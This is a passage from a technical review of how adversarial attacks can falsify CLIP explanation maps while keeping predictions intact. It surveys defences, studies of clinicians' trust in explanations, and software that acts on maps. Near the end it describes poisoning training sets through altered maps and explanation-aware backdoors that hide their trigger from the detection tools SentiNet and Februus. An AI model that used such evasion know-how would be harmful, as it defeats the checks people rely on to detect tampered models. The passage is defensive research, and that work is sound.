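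This could distort the maps from explanation methods that follow attention through all layers, like that of Chefer and colleagues. These methods might place heat on a white wall because the first layer attends to it, even though the wall contributes almost nothing specific to the prediction. Such heat could also be very stable under attack, for the same reason that a map which always highlights the centre is stable. Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer's attention, so it should be less affected. Nie and colleagues studied accuracy and attention but did not test whether explanation maps change in this way.

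*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audits 22 vision-language models, including six robust encoders (four FARE and two TeCoA). It uses the method of Chefer and colleagues to draw maps for robust encoders. Some test images have misleading words on them, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. In the examples shown, the highlighted area in standard CLIP's maps shifts from the object to the words. The robust encoders' maps are smoother and less concentrated, but they still highlight the words. On 1,000 photographs with misleading labels attached to the objects, the robust encoders were right only 31.6% of the time, less often than standard CLIP.

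The audit is good evidence that robustness to tiny perturbations does not extend to large, visible changes, but it does little to show that the maps are false. CLIP responds to words in images and often misclassifies these photographs because of them, so a map that highlights the word may be correct. The comparison of maps also uses only a few examples and no measurements.

### Adversarial training against attacks on maps

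Noppel ran the experiment that the other studies lack, on ordinary image classifiers. He attacked the maps of adversarially trained networks directly, and he also tested whether training on attacked maps gives better protection. The simplest form of this explanation-aware adversarial training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x',y)+\lambda\,d\big(h_\theta(x'),h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

For each batch, an attack on the current network θ produces the altered images x'. The attack has the goal that the defender expects an attacker to have, such as changing the map while keeping the prediction. The first term trains the network to predict the correct category y. The second trains it to make the map of the altered image similar to the map that the original network θ₀ gives for the clean image.

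An older defence, RAR, compares two maps from the network in training, so a network that produces the same map for every image satisfies its penalty perfectly. Noppel's penalty rules this out by comparing the maps with those of the original network. However, it also preserves any errors in the original maps, because no true map is available as a target.

He extended PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, three standard forms of adversarial training, in this way. He compared the extended versions with the ordinary ones, with RAR, and with CRC and ATEX, two defences that do not train on attacks. CRC penalises differences between the gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. ATEX perturbs images at right angles to the gradient and penalises the resulting changes in the output.

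The networks were small (ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10), and the maps came from GradCAM. The attacker had full access, a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per image, and Noppel tuned the attack separately for each defended network. The targeted attacks aimed to make the map show a square. Noppel set the threshold for success using seven annotators' judgments of which maps came close enough to the square. On undefended networks, attacks meant to change both the prediction and the map succeeded 99% of the time.

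Ordinary adversarial training protected the maps best. All three versions cut the success rate of the targeted prediction-preserving attack to 0%, although none had been trained on attacks against maps. When the attacker only wanted the map to change, the mean squared difference from the clean map stayed at or below 0.023, with heat on a scale from 0 to 1. The training itself had changed the clean maps by up to 0.047, so the defence may have altered them more than the attacker could afterwards.

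Most of the specialised defences failed against prediction-preserving attacks. RAR, CRC, ATEX and the explanation-aware versions of PGD-AT and MART all had high rates of fooled maps. Only the explanation-aware version of TRADES resisted these attacks.

The loss functions may explain this. A prediction-preserving attack pushes the image towards its correct category, so the altered images are easy to classify and the first term of the loss is already small. Training on them therefore does little to steady the network's outputs. TRADES adds a penalty on any difference between the outputs for the clean and the altered image. MART has the same penalty but multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct category, which almost removes it for images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. If this explanation is right, training the network to keep its outputs steady protects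 the maps, which is the assumption behind the original argument.

The amount of training may also have played a part. The ordinary versions trained for ten epochs, while the explanation-aware ones trained for three during Noppel's search for good settings and three more with the best settings. Longer training might narrow the gap, but it would take a lot of computing time. In one comparison, training took 91 to 96 seconds for the ordinary versions and 589 to 607 seconds for the explanation-aware ones. The attack on a map needs many more steps to converge, so Noppel used 200 steps per training image instead of 7.

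A defender also cannot know an attacker's goal in advance. Noppel therefore tested networks against attack goals they had not been trained against, and against target maps that highlighted the left or right half of the image. Defences based on adversarial training transferred well between the two halves. Ordinary adversarial training also did well across attack goals. This is useful in practice because the defender does not have to choose an explanation method or guess a target map.

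Noppel's result is the strongest evidence that robust predictions can protect maps, because the attacker adapted to each defence. It may not carry over to CLIP's patch-text similarity maps. In a ResNet, the average of the last feature maps feeds the final linear layer. When GradCAM is applied to those feature maps, its heat before the ReLU sums to the category's score, apart from constants. Keeping the score stable therefore limits changes in at least the total heat, and both come from the same features. CLIP's score has no such connection with the final patch outputs. Grad-ECLIP maps are closer to Noppel's case, since their heat comes from the values that the class token uses.

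### Smoothing and certified bounds

A defender can also leave the network alone and change how the map is made. If the map is an average over many noisy copies of the image, no single perturbation can change it abruptly, and one can calculate a limit that holds for every possible attack. Suppose an explanation method gives each patch a heat between 0 and 1, and let h̄ be its average over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then

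$$|\bar h_p(x+\delta)-\bar h_p(x)|\le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side measures how much the noisy copies of the clean image differ statistically from those of the attacked one. It is 0 if the two sets of copies overlap completely and approaches 1 as the overlap disappears. If they overlap almost completely, their averages must be almost equal. The limit makes no assumption about the network, so it covers patch-text similarity maps as well as gradient maps. If it is 0.1 and two patches differ in average heat by more than 0.2, no attacker within the budget can reverse their order.

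For small pixel changes spread over a whole image, however, the guarantee is very weak. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, which is already heavy noise, the limit stays below 0.1 only if ‖δ‖ is at most 0.063. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, that is about 0.04/255 per value, a hundredth of the budget in X-Shift. To cover 4/255, σ would have to be about 24, which would completely hide the photograph. Real maps may be much steadier than this worst case, but evidence for that has to come from attacks, not from the certificate.

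A real defence also has to run the network many times for each map, and it can only estimate the average, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the map is stable, and a map that was wrong before the attack could be certified too.

Other explanation methods are each designed to resist one particular manipulation. The β-smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues helps less on CLIP, whose activation function is already smooth. DiffGradCAM, by Piland and colleagues, explains a category's score relative to the scores of other categories, so anything a manipulated model adds equally to all of them cancels out. For CLIP, one could subtract the map for a rival category from the map for the predicted one. That would remove any change shared by all the maps, but an attacker who perturbs the image can target the difference directly.

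### CLIP defences that keep maps steady

Two defences for CLIP already include explanation maps in their training. Both treat a shifted map as a symptom of an attack on the prediction. One of them, TGA-ZSR by Yu and colleagues, trains the model to keep the patch-text similarity map of an attacked image close to the original encoder's map of the clean image.

The other is CBA-FAPT, by Feng and colleagues, who had found that attacks on CLIP's prediction shift the heat over the words as well as over the image. They leave CLIP's own weights unchanged and learn a few additional input vectors ("prompts") for both encoders, from at most 16 labelled images per category. Their loss is

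$$L_{nat}+\alpha L_{adv}+\beta L_{image}+\gamma L_{text}$$

The first two terms reward correct predictions on clean and attacked images. L_image is the distance between the image maps before and after the attack. L_text makes the same comparison for the text maps, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Feng and colleagues chose it because most of the heat in a text map is on a few words, and the divergence changes sharply when that heat moves.

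The prompts were trained on ImageNet and tested on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, with perturbations of 1/255. Average accuracy under attack was 24.7%, compared with 24.2% for FAP, the best earlier method, and clean accuracy was 49.7% compared with 47.8%. The advantage was larger in a test on categories left out of training, where accuracy under attack rose from 21.9% to 25.4%.

In an ablation on those unseen categories, accuracy under attack was 20.3% with the adversarial term alone. Adding the clean-image term raised it to 23.4%, then adding the image maps raised it to 24.2%, and adding the text maps raised it to 25.4%. The two map terms together contributed about two points, somewhat less than the clean-image term. The tables do not include how far the maps still moved after training.

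A prediction-preserving attack falls outside the aim of both defences because of the images they train on. Let δ* be the perturbation that raises the prediction loss most. Both defences penalise the movement of the map A at that perturbation, which can never exceed the largest movement within the budget:

$$d\big(A(x+\delta^*),A(x)\big)\le\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}d\big(A(x+\delta),A(x)\big)$$

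TGA-ZSR uses the original encoder's map of the clean image as the reference, but the same argument applies. Training reduces the left-hand side. An attack like X-Shift searches for a large value of the right-hand side among perturbations that keep the predicted category. These perturbations can lie in quite different directions from δ*. The accuracy tables would not reveal such an attack either, since every successfully manipulated image would count as a correct classification.

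The defences may still help protect the maps, even though they were not designed to. Noppel's networks resisted attacks on their maps that were not used in training. Unlike FARE, TGA-ZSR also trains the final patch outputs directly. But its training targets are the original encoder's maps, and Li and colleagues found that for ViT-B/32 these maps highlight the background more than the foreground on average. A network that reproduced them under every attack would have stable maps that often highlight the wrong region.

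The main experiments on robust CLIP encoders do not test whether an attack can change the explanation maps of a TeCoA or FARE model while preserving its prediction. Gong and colleagues used their own fine-tuned encoder to make maps of unattacked images. The misleading words in the audit by Jia and colleagues can change the prediction, and Babadi and Karimipour tested X-Shift on CLIP's original encoders.

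Such a test would need only the published weights and an attack like X-Shift. The attacker would have to compute the perturbations on the robust encoder itself, since those made for standard CLIP might fail there simply because they don't transfer. Measuring both patch-text similarity and Grad-ECLIP maps would help locate any protection. If both were more stable under attack than in standard CLIP, the filter in the first layer would be a likely cause. If only the Grad-ECLIP maps were more stable, the protection would probably depend on the path to the score and not extend to the final patch outputs.

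## What a false map does to human trust

No defence so far guarantees that CLIP's explanation maps are true, so a person may see a false map beside a correct prediction. That would cause harm only if four conditions hold:

1. People look at the map beside the prediction.
2. The map changes how far they rely on the prediction.
3. An attacker can alter the image before the model reads it.
4. A false map gives the attacker something that a false prediction would not.

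No one seems to have published an experiment in which people saw CLIP maps that an attacker had manipulated. The evidence on how people react comes from other kinds of explanation, some false, some missing what mattered, and some openly showing that a model was biased.

### A correct diagnosis with a false map

Babadi and Karimipour motivate X-Shift with a hospital example. A system built on a model like CLIP helps a radiologist diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. It correctly predicts pneumonia, but a small perturbation has moved the highlighted area of its explanation map from the affected part of the lung to a clinically irrelevant region. They suggest the radiologist may doubt the diagnosis or misread the evidence, which could delay treatment or lead to a wrong decision. The example is only an illustration, because they tested X-Shift on everyday photographs, not medical images.

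Suppose a patient has pneumonia in the lower right lung. After an attack, the model still correctly predicts pneumonia, but its explanation map highlights the left shoulder. The radiologist can't see that the attack changed the X-ray. The errors she might make depend on how she treats the map.

| How she treats the map | This patient | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it as an account of the model's reasons | She may reject a correct prediction and miss or delay the diagnosis | She may stop using a model that works |
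| Trusts it as a pointer to the disease | She may accept the diagnosis but examine or report the wrong area | She may make the same mistake whenever a map is false |
| Distrusts it | She relies on the prediction and her own reading, so the attack fails | She may dismiss a true map that reveals a real error |
| Ignores it | The attack has no effect | True maps cannot help her either |

The most harmful error starts from sensible reasoning. A radiologist should be suspicious of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a shoulder, and hospitals might display maps so that doctors can catch such a model. The radiologist is wrong to distrust this model only because the map falsely shows it relying on the shoulder.

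The harm also depends on how obvious the pneumonia is. If it is obvious, she will diagnose it whatever the screen shows. A false map matters most when the signs are faint and the model's answer would have settled her doubts. X-Shift may also be too weak to move the highlighting so clearly, since on average it left most of the highlighted area in place.

### Whether people use the map

One objection to taking this threat seriously is that doctors pay little attention to maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it only to 88.5%, and this further gain was not statistically significant.

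In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explanations did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the AI's suggestion either. One possible reason the paper gives is that the suggestion alone had already persuaded most people. Another is that the repetitive task led them to decide early whether to use the explanations. A third is that several participants found the listed factors physiologically implausible.

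Even when people read an explanation, whether they agree with it may have little effect on their trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians gave as reasons for a diagnosis with the AI's. When both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between the clinicians' trust and the overlap in reasons was only 0.087. Doctors may therefore trust a model almost as much when its explanation differs from their own, though a correlation across ordinary cases is weak evidence of how they would react to an absurd explanation.

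People may have used the map even if the average did not change, because maps may help some readers and mislead others, and these effects can cancel out. Also, when the AI's answer is already good, a true explanation can do little to improve a person's decision, but a false one can make it worse.

An experiment on insulin doses supports this reply. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their doses differed from those a panel of specialists recommended by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The clinicians' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.79 with the dose alone and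 8.49 with the explanation as well.

For 10 cases, He and colleagues then kept the AI's real dose but showed a false explanation beside it. They made these explanations by shuffling the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that none was plausible by accident. The clinicians did not know the explanations were false. The benefit of AI assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, and clinicians with one to three years of experience were especially vulnerable.

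This experiment is the closest to a prediction-preserving attack because only the explanation was false. It is still limited evidence about maps, because the explanations were lists of factors, the errors arose by chance rather than from an attack, and the test was very small. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may have come from clinicians feeling less confident about doses they still chose well.

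Radiologists in another experiment clearly did use explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), they looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1% when they saw only the AI's output and 83.8% when they also saw explanations, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

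Radiologists with and without explanations had the same average disease detection rate, 90.4%. If this is the share of diseased images they recognised, the whole gain came from healthy images. In that case, radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy images without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations seem to have helped them dismiss false alarms. An attacker might exploit this by moving the map's highlighting off a real lesion, so that the radiologist dismisses a correct alarm.

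How often people see an explanation also depends on the software. In the insulin system that He and colleagues installed at a Shanghai hospital, clinicians have to click a button to see the explanation. A false one would mislead only those who choose to check, probably the more careful clinicians or those already in doubt.

### How far explanations change reliance

The largest effect on trust comes from an experiment on hiding a model's bias. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

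They also generated three explanations of the model as if-then rules. Each explanation matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants in the test data. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Share who trusted the model |
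|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, and the 9.1% is presumably one person out of eleven, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written comments also show that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared.

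The misleading explanations could match the model's predictions because other facts are correlated with race and gender. In the simplest case, the model uses one number and the explanation uses another that always equals it. The explanation reproduces every prediction but is based on the wrong factor. Agreement with the model's predictions on ordinary data therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Changing only one of the factors would reveal the difference, much as a deletion test does for maps.

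A false map would probably have a smaller effect than these rules, because the students had no other evidence about the model, whereas a radiologist can examine the X-ray herself. The remaining six students could request further explanations, such as how the model treated different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

In a larger experiment, clinicians responded much less to explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw a normal model's predictions for some patients and a systematically biased model's predictions for others. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random,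 also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The normal model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The confidence interval for the difference between those two losses runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have made the loss slightly worse or usefully reduced it.

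According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly failed to act on this warning. If people overlook true warnings, they may also overlook a false map that makes a correct prediction look badly founded. Someone who wants doctors to accept a bad model might also have little need to falsify its maps.

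The law students may have reacted more strongly because they recognised at once that race and gender were unacceptable. Low bone density is a subtler sign of trouble, and the clinicians were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not specialists in reading X-rays. They were also diagnosing patients rather than deciding whether to adopt a model. A false map is probably most persuasive when it shows or hides something the viewer already has a firm opinion about.

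Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, support this. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions. Their confidence in the AI rose when the explanation matched what they had seen and fell when it exposed an error. An attack that moves the highlighting off a lesion could make the AI appear to have made such an error. But the interviews only cover how radiologists describe their reactions, so they don't establish whether a false map would change their decisions.

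*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found mixed results. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of these studies, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Higher trust is useful only if the predictions are reliable, and *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

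The form of an explanation can matter as well as its content. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) tested written explanations from language models. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic results, while a list of alternative diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. These results may not carry over to heatmaps, but they suggest that a familiar format can itself encourage people to rely on a model when they shouldn't.

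### How an attacker could reach the image

The attacker has to alter the image before the model processes it. This is easy when the attacker supplies the image, for example by uploading a product photograph to an online marketplace. It is harder in a hospital, where the attacker would need access to the scanner, the stored images or the software that passes them to the model.

Another obstacle for attackers is that most attacks on explanations require knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, as Pachl, Langer and colleagues note in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of research up to March 2024. They therefore consider AI developers and malicious insiders the likeliest attackers. CLIP's public weights make such attacks easier, but a medical product may well use a privately fine-tuned version.

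An attacker with access to the image and the model can probably change the explanation maps of medical images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on chest X-rays of children, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. They used eight networks, none of them CLIP, that they had fine-tuned on these images. Their attack lowers the heat on the pixels that mattered most in the clean map and rejects any altered image that changes the prediction. The perturbation budget was 2/255, half that of X-Shift.

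They compared the maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The table gives the range of average similarities for the chest X-rays across four networks of each kind.

| Kind of network | Explanation method | Similarity of clean and attacked maps |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | AttnLRP | 0.53–0.92 |
| Vision transformer | LibraGrad | 0.27–0.39 |
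| Convolutional | SmoothGrad | 0.64–0.93 |
| Convolutional | Grad-CAM++ | 0.35–0.42 |

On the plain vision transformer, whose design is closest to that of CLIP's image encoder, the similarity was 0.92 with the explanation method AttnLRP but 0.27 with another, LibraGrad. A hospital could therefore make the attack much harder by choosing the right method. Repetto and colleagues did not test whether the new maps were false, or whether doctors noticed the changes or made worse decisions.

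Ordinary image processing sometimes changed the maps more than the attack did. For skin photographs on the plain vision transformer, the similarity of AttnLRP maps was 0.95 after the attack and 0.76 after JPEG compression. The comparison is not entirely fair, because compression also reduced the network's accuracy from 93% to 80%, and the map may need to change when the prediction does. Still, it suggests that doctors may see strange maps without an attack, which would make deliberate manipulation easier to mistake for a technical fault.

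### What the attacker gains

Someone who can alter the image could usually change the prediction instead of the map, which would probably be a better way to cause wrong diagnoses. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% alone, 77.4% with the normal model and its explanations, and 63.9% with the biased predictions and explanations. If false maps made clinicians disregard the normal model completely, their accuracy would presumably return to 73.0%. Very roughly, then, discrediting a good model would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while supplying bad predictions would lower it by about 13.

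The comparison counts only the harm a false map does by making people ignore the model. In the insulin experiment, false explanations sometimes left clinicians worse off than they had been without AI. An attacker could also do better by targeting the map if the prediction is hard to change, for example because the encoder resists attacks on the prediction or a second system checks the model's answers.

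A false map is also more useful to an attacker when people treat the map as an answer. Pachl and colleagues describe an attack on a CT scan that leaves the diagnosis unchanged but moves the highlighted region, which could mislead a radiologist about where to take a biopsy. If the sample came from healthy tissue, the doctors might wrongly conclude that the patient had no cancer. The radiologist would normally examine the scan as well, so the attack would succeed only if she relied too much on the map.

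An attacker who wants a human to overrule the model can benefit from making a correct answer look wrong. For example, if a marketplace uses CLIP to flag photographs of counterfeit handbags and a reviewer checks each flag with an explanation map, a seller could try to make the map highlight the table instead of the bag's logo, so that the flag looks like a mistake. A seller who could make the model miss the bag wouldn't need this attack, but it might help if the model resists attacks on its predictions. It might also help a rival who wants reviewers to lose confidence in a system whose measured accuracy remains high.

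The attacker, usually the company that runs the system, needs a false map to hide bias because it wants to keep the biased predictions. The bail experiment shows how much trust this kind of concealment might gain.

A supplier might also manipulate explanation maps to pass an audit. Repetto and colleagues point out that a perturbation can make an explanation look clinically valid when the model relies on irrelevant or biased features. The supplier could prepare the test images so that every map highlights the lung. The objection that busy doctors ignore maps is weaker here, because an auditor who asks for maps intends to study them. Auditors can defend against this by choosing their own images and running deletion tests.

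### What the EU AI Act requires

Pachl and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid but does not require explanation maps. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a heatmap alone would hardly provide.

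The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Act does not mention manipulated explanations. Article 15 comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Its examples include inputs designed to make a model err, but an image altered by X-Shift still gets the right prediction. Whether the article covers such an attack may depend on whether a map counts as an output. There is a good case that it does when people use the map to oversee the system, although a supplier could read the article more narrowly and test only the system's predictions. The rule about outsiders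 would not cover a supplier that falsifies its own maps, so an authority would have to rely on the Act's transparency and oversight duties.

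## What happens when software acts on the map

A person who sees a strange explanation map can go back and look at the image, but a program that takes the map as input usually just applies a fixed rule, such as cropping the image to the highest-scoring patches, and passes the result on.

Let G be such a program. It receives an image x and the map h(x), and produces a result. After an attack turns x into x', CLIP's prediction is the same if F(x') = F(x). But the user sees the program's result, which is the same only if

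$$G\big(x',h(x')\big)=G\big(x,h(x)\big)$$

A robust prediction does not guarantee a trustworthy explanation map, so an unchanged prediction shows only that one stage of the system withstood the attack. When software acts on the map, the map is an intermediate output of the system, and an attack on it can be as harmful as an attack on the prediction.

What makes a map good also depends on how the program uses it. A robot that drives to the hottest point needs the object's location, not the evidence CLIP relied on. A faithful map that highlights the water around a boat could send the robot into the water. The "honest report" objection matters less here, because the robot goes to the wrong place when an attack moves the hottest point, even if the map correctly describes the model. A security tool that searches for the region behind a suspicious prediction does need a faithful map.

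### A crop that loses four patches

Suppose a program uses CLIP with ViT-B/32 to find parcels in photographs. It crops each photograph to the 12 highest-scoring patches of the 7×7 explanation map, about a quarter of the total, and a second program reads the address from the crop. In one photograph, these patches form a block three high and four wide over the parcel, and the address label fills the block's top row.

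An attack then replaces four of the top 12 patches. The row with the label drops out, and a row of the table below the parcel takes its place. CLIP still predicts "parcel", but the crop now shows eight patches of cardboard and four of table. It has lost a third of its original content (4,096 of 12,288 pixels), including the entire address.

The overlap between the two selections is 8/16, or 0.50, which is within the range that Babadi and Karimipour reported for X-Shift. The overlap would also be 0.50 if the attack had removed four patches of blank cardboard, but the second program could then still read the address. The harm therefore depends on which patches the attack adds or removes, and the X-Shift results do not show that an attacker can choose them.

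Whether the crop includes the address also depends on the cropping rule. Many programs would cut out the smallest rectangle that contains all the selected patches. If the four new patches were in the corners of the photograph, that rectangle would cover the whole image and include the address. But in the example, the rectangle moves down by one row and cuts off the label. Adding a margin of one patch on every side would bring the label back, but the crop would contain 30 patches instead of 12. The second program could also go back to the full photograph whenever it finds no address.

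### Robots that search for objects

The CLIP on Wheels system lets a robot search for an object that a user names in words, such as "toy airplane". *CoWs on PASTURE* (Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tests several versions in simulated rooms. One version uses the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues to draw a heat map for the text on each camera image, then uses a depth camera to project the heat onto a floor plan. The robot explores until the heat at some location exceeds a threshold, then drives there and issues a stop command, which ends the search.

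In this version, the map determines both whether the robot registers the object as found and where the robot goes, so an attack has no separate prediction to preserve.

Gadre and colleagues left out the usual rescaling of the map to values between 0 and 1 after noticing that, without it, the heat was high when the object was in view and low otherwise. An attacker would therefore have to push the unscaled heat across the threshold. The main measurements of X-Shift compare which patches rank highest, so they don't show whether X-Shift could do this.

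The floor plan keeps the highest heat each place has received, so a single manipulated camera image could create a false destination that later images would not erase. Hiding an object would be harder, because the attacker would have to keep its heat low in every image that shows it. Small shifts in the heat's position might do no harm, since a search counts as successful if the robot stops within one metre of a visible target. The attacker would probably need access to the camera feed, because pixel changes of a few brightness levels are difficult to reproduce in a real room.

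These points about an attack are inferences, because the main experiments included errors in the robot's movements but no attacker. The experiments do show how much ordinary errors in locating objects reduce the robot's success. In a standard set of rooms, the best version using CLIP relevance maps found the object in 15.2% of searches, while the best version using OWL-ViT, a model trained specifically to locate objects, found it in 27.5%. *Can an Embodied Agent Find Your "Cat-shaped Mug"?* (2023) likewise suggests that CLIP on Wheels performs poorly because CLIP fails to locate the target. An attack could cause few additional failures in a robot that already fails in more than five out of six searches, but the same attack could matter more for a better robot.

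The robot in *Online Embedding Multi-Scale CLIP Features into 3D Maps* (2024) stores CLIP embeddings in a 3D map of its surroundings and drives to places that match the user's text closely enough. If it finds no reachable match and has nowhere left to explore, it gradually lowers the threshold for a match. An attacker who hid the right object could therefore make the robot drive to a wrong one.

Semantic Abstraction, a system from 2022, gives CLIP's relevance maps to a second network that infers the 3D position and shape of objects. A false hot spot could lead that network to place an object where there is none, although the network might learn to ignore hot spots that don't fit the shape of the scene.

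### Maps as training labels

CLIP-ES, from 2023, uses CLIP's maps to create training labels for segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to a category. The training photographs already come with a list of the objects they show, so CLIP only has to supply the map and does not have to predict the category. Whether an attack preserves the prediction therefore does not matter.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) uses CLIP's explanation maps to train a second classifier. A user describes the task in words, and GradCAM marks the regions of each training image that matter for CLIP's score for that description. Training then uses these regions to guide the second classifier's attention.

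In both cases, attacking the map would be a form of poisoning. An attacker could publish altered photographs with correct captions, and the resulting model would later make mistakes on images the attacker never touched. This is harder than corrupting a single crop, because a training set can contain thousands of photographs and random errors in their maps would partly cancel out. The attacker would have to alter many photographs consistently, for example by always moving the heat from a bird to the branch under it.

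### Maps that darken part of a picture

*Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) uses CLIP's maps to help a larger model answer questions about images. CLIP produces a map for the question, and software multiplies each pixel's value by the map's heat at that point, which darkens cold regions. The larger model then answers from the altered image.

The heat at each patch combines two values, a and b:

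$$\Psi=a+b-ab$$

The value a measures how well the question matches what the patch contributes to the class token in the last few layers. The value b is 1 minus the similarity between the question and the patch's final output. Yu and colleagues subtract this similarity because they noticed it is highest for backgrounds and large plain areas, the same reversal that Li and colleagues found in CLIP's ordinary maps. The combined heat is high if either value is high.

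An attack like X-Shift targets the final patch outputs, so it would mainly affect b. Objects named in the question would have some protection because a keeps them bright. Regions that are needed to answer the question but not named in it would be more exposed.

Suppose a user asks "Is the shop still open?" about a street photograph with a clock in it. The clock has a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, for a combined heat of 0.92. If an attack lowers b to 0.1, the heat falls to 0.28, and a nearly white clock face with a pixel value of 250 becomes a dark grey of 70. The software also averages the heat over neighbouring pixels, which would soften the effect.

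The attacker might not need to know the user's question. Many hot spots in CLIP's maps appear whatever the text is, so b may depend only weakly on the question.

The main experiments used ordinary images and no attacker, but still show that a poor map can be worse than none. LLaVA, the larger model in this comparison, scored 85.5 without a map on MME, a collection of yes-or-no questions. Its score rose to 87.2 with maps from the best of three CLIP encoders but fell to 83.5 with maps from either of the other two.

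Yu and colleagues also tested a possible safeguard, using maps from LLaVA itself. They asked LLaVA whether the highlighted regions supported an answer and, if not, gave it the original picture. This improved the results further, whereas telling LLaVA that the answer was in the highlighted regions made them worse. The same check might catch some false maps, but only if LLaVA can detect that something important is missing from a darkened picture.

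The method is still in use. *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on it to reduce how often models describe objects that are not in the image, and again takes the maps from CLIP or LLaVA. LLaVA's maps come from its attention, which may also be open to manipulation. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that when the regions such models attend to most are perturbed, their attention tends to shift to the next most prominent regions. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the 2025 method, or the robots and training methods described above, against an attack on the map.

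### Security tools that read maps

The best evidence that a false map can make software fail comes from SentiNet and Februus, two tools that protect image classifiers against backdoors. Neither was built for CLIP. Both use GradCAM maps to find the trigger because they assume that a backdoored model relies heavily on the trigger.

SentiNet checks each image for a trigger by drawing maps for the predicted category and a few other likely ones, then cutting out the region where the heat exceeds a threshold. It pastes that region onto clean images and, for comparison, does the same with random noise of the same shape. If the region makes the model assign the clean images to the original image's predicted category, it probably contains a trigger. Februus removes the hot region from every image, rather than rejecting suspicious ones, and has a generative network fill the gap before the model makes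 its prediction.

Noppel tested both tools on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One classifier had an ordinary backdoor, and others had an explanation-aware backdoor that kept the map the same as it would have been without the trigger. Where two versions of this second backdoor had different results, the table gives a range.

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that also controls the map |
|---|---|---|
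| Overlap between the trigger and the region SentiNet cuts out | 0.71 | 0.00–0.01 |
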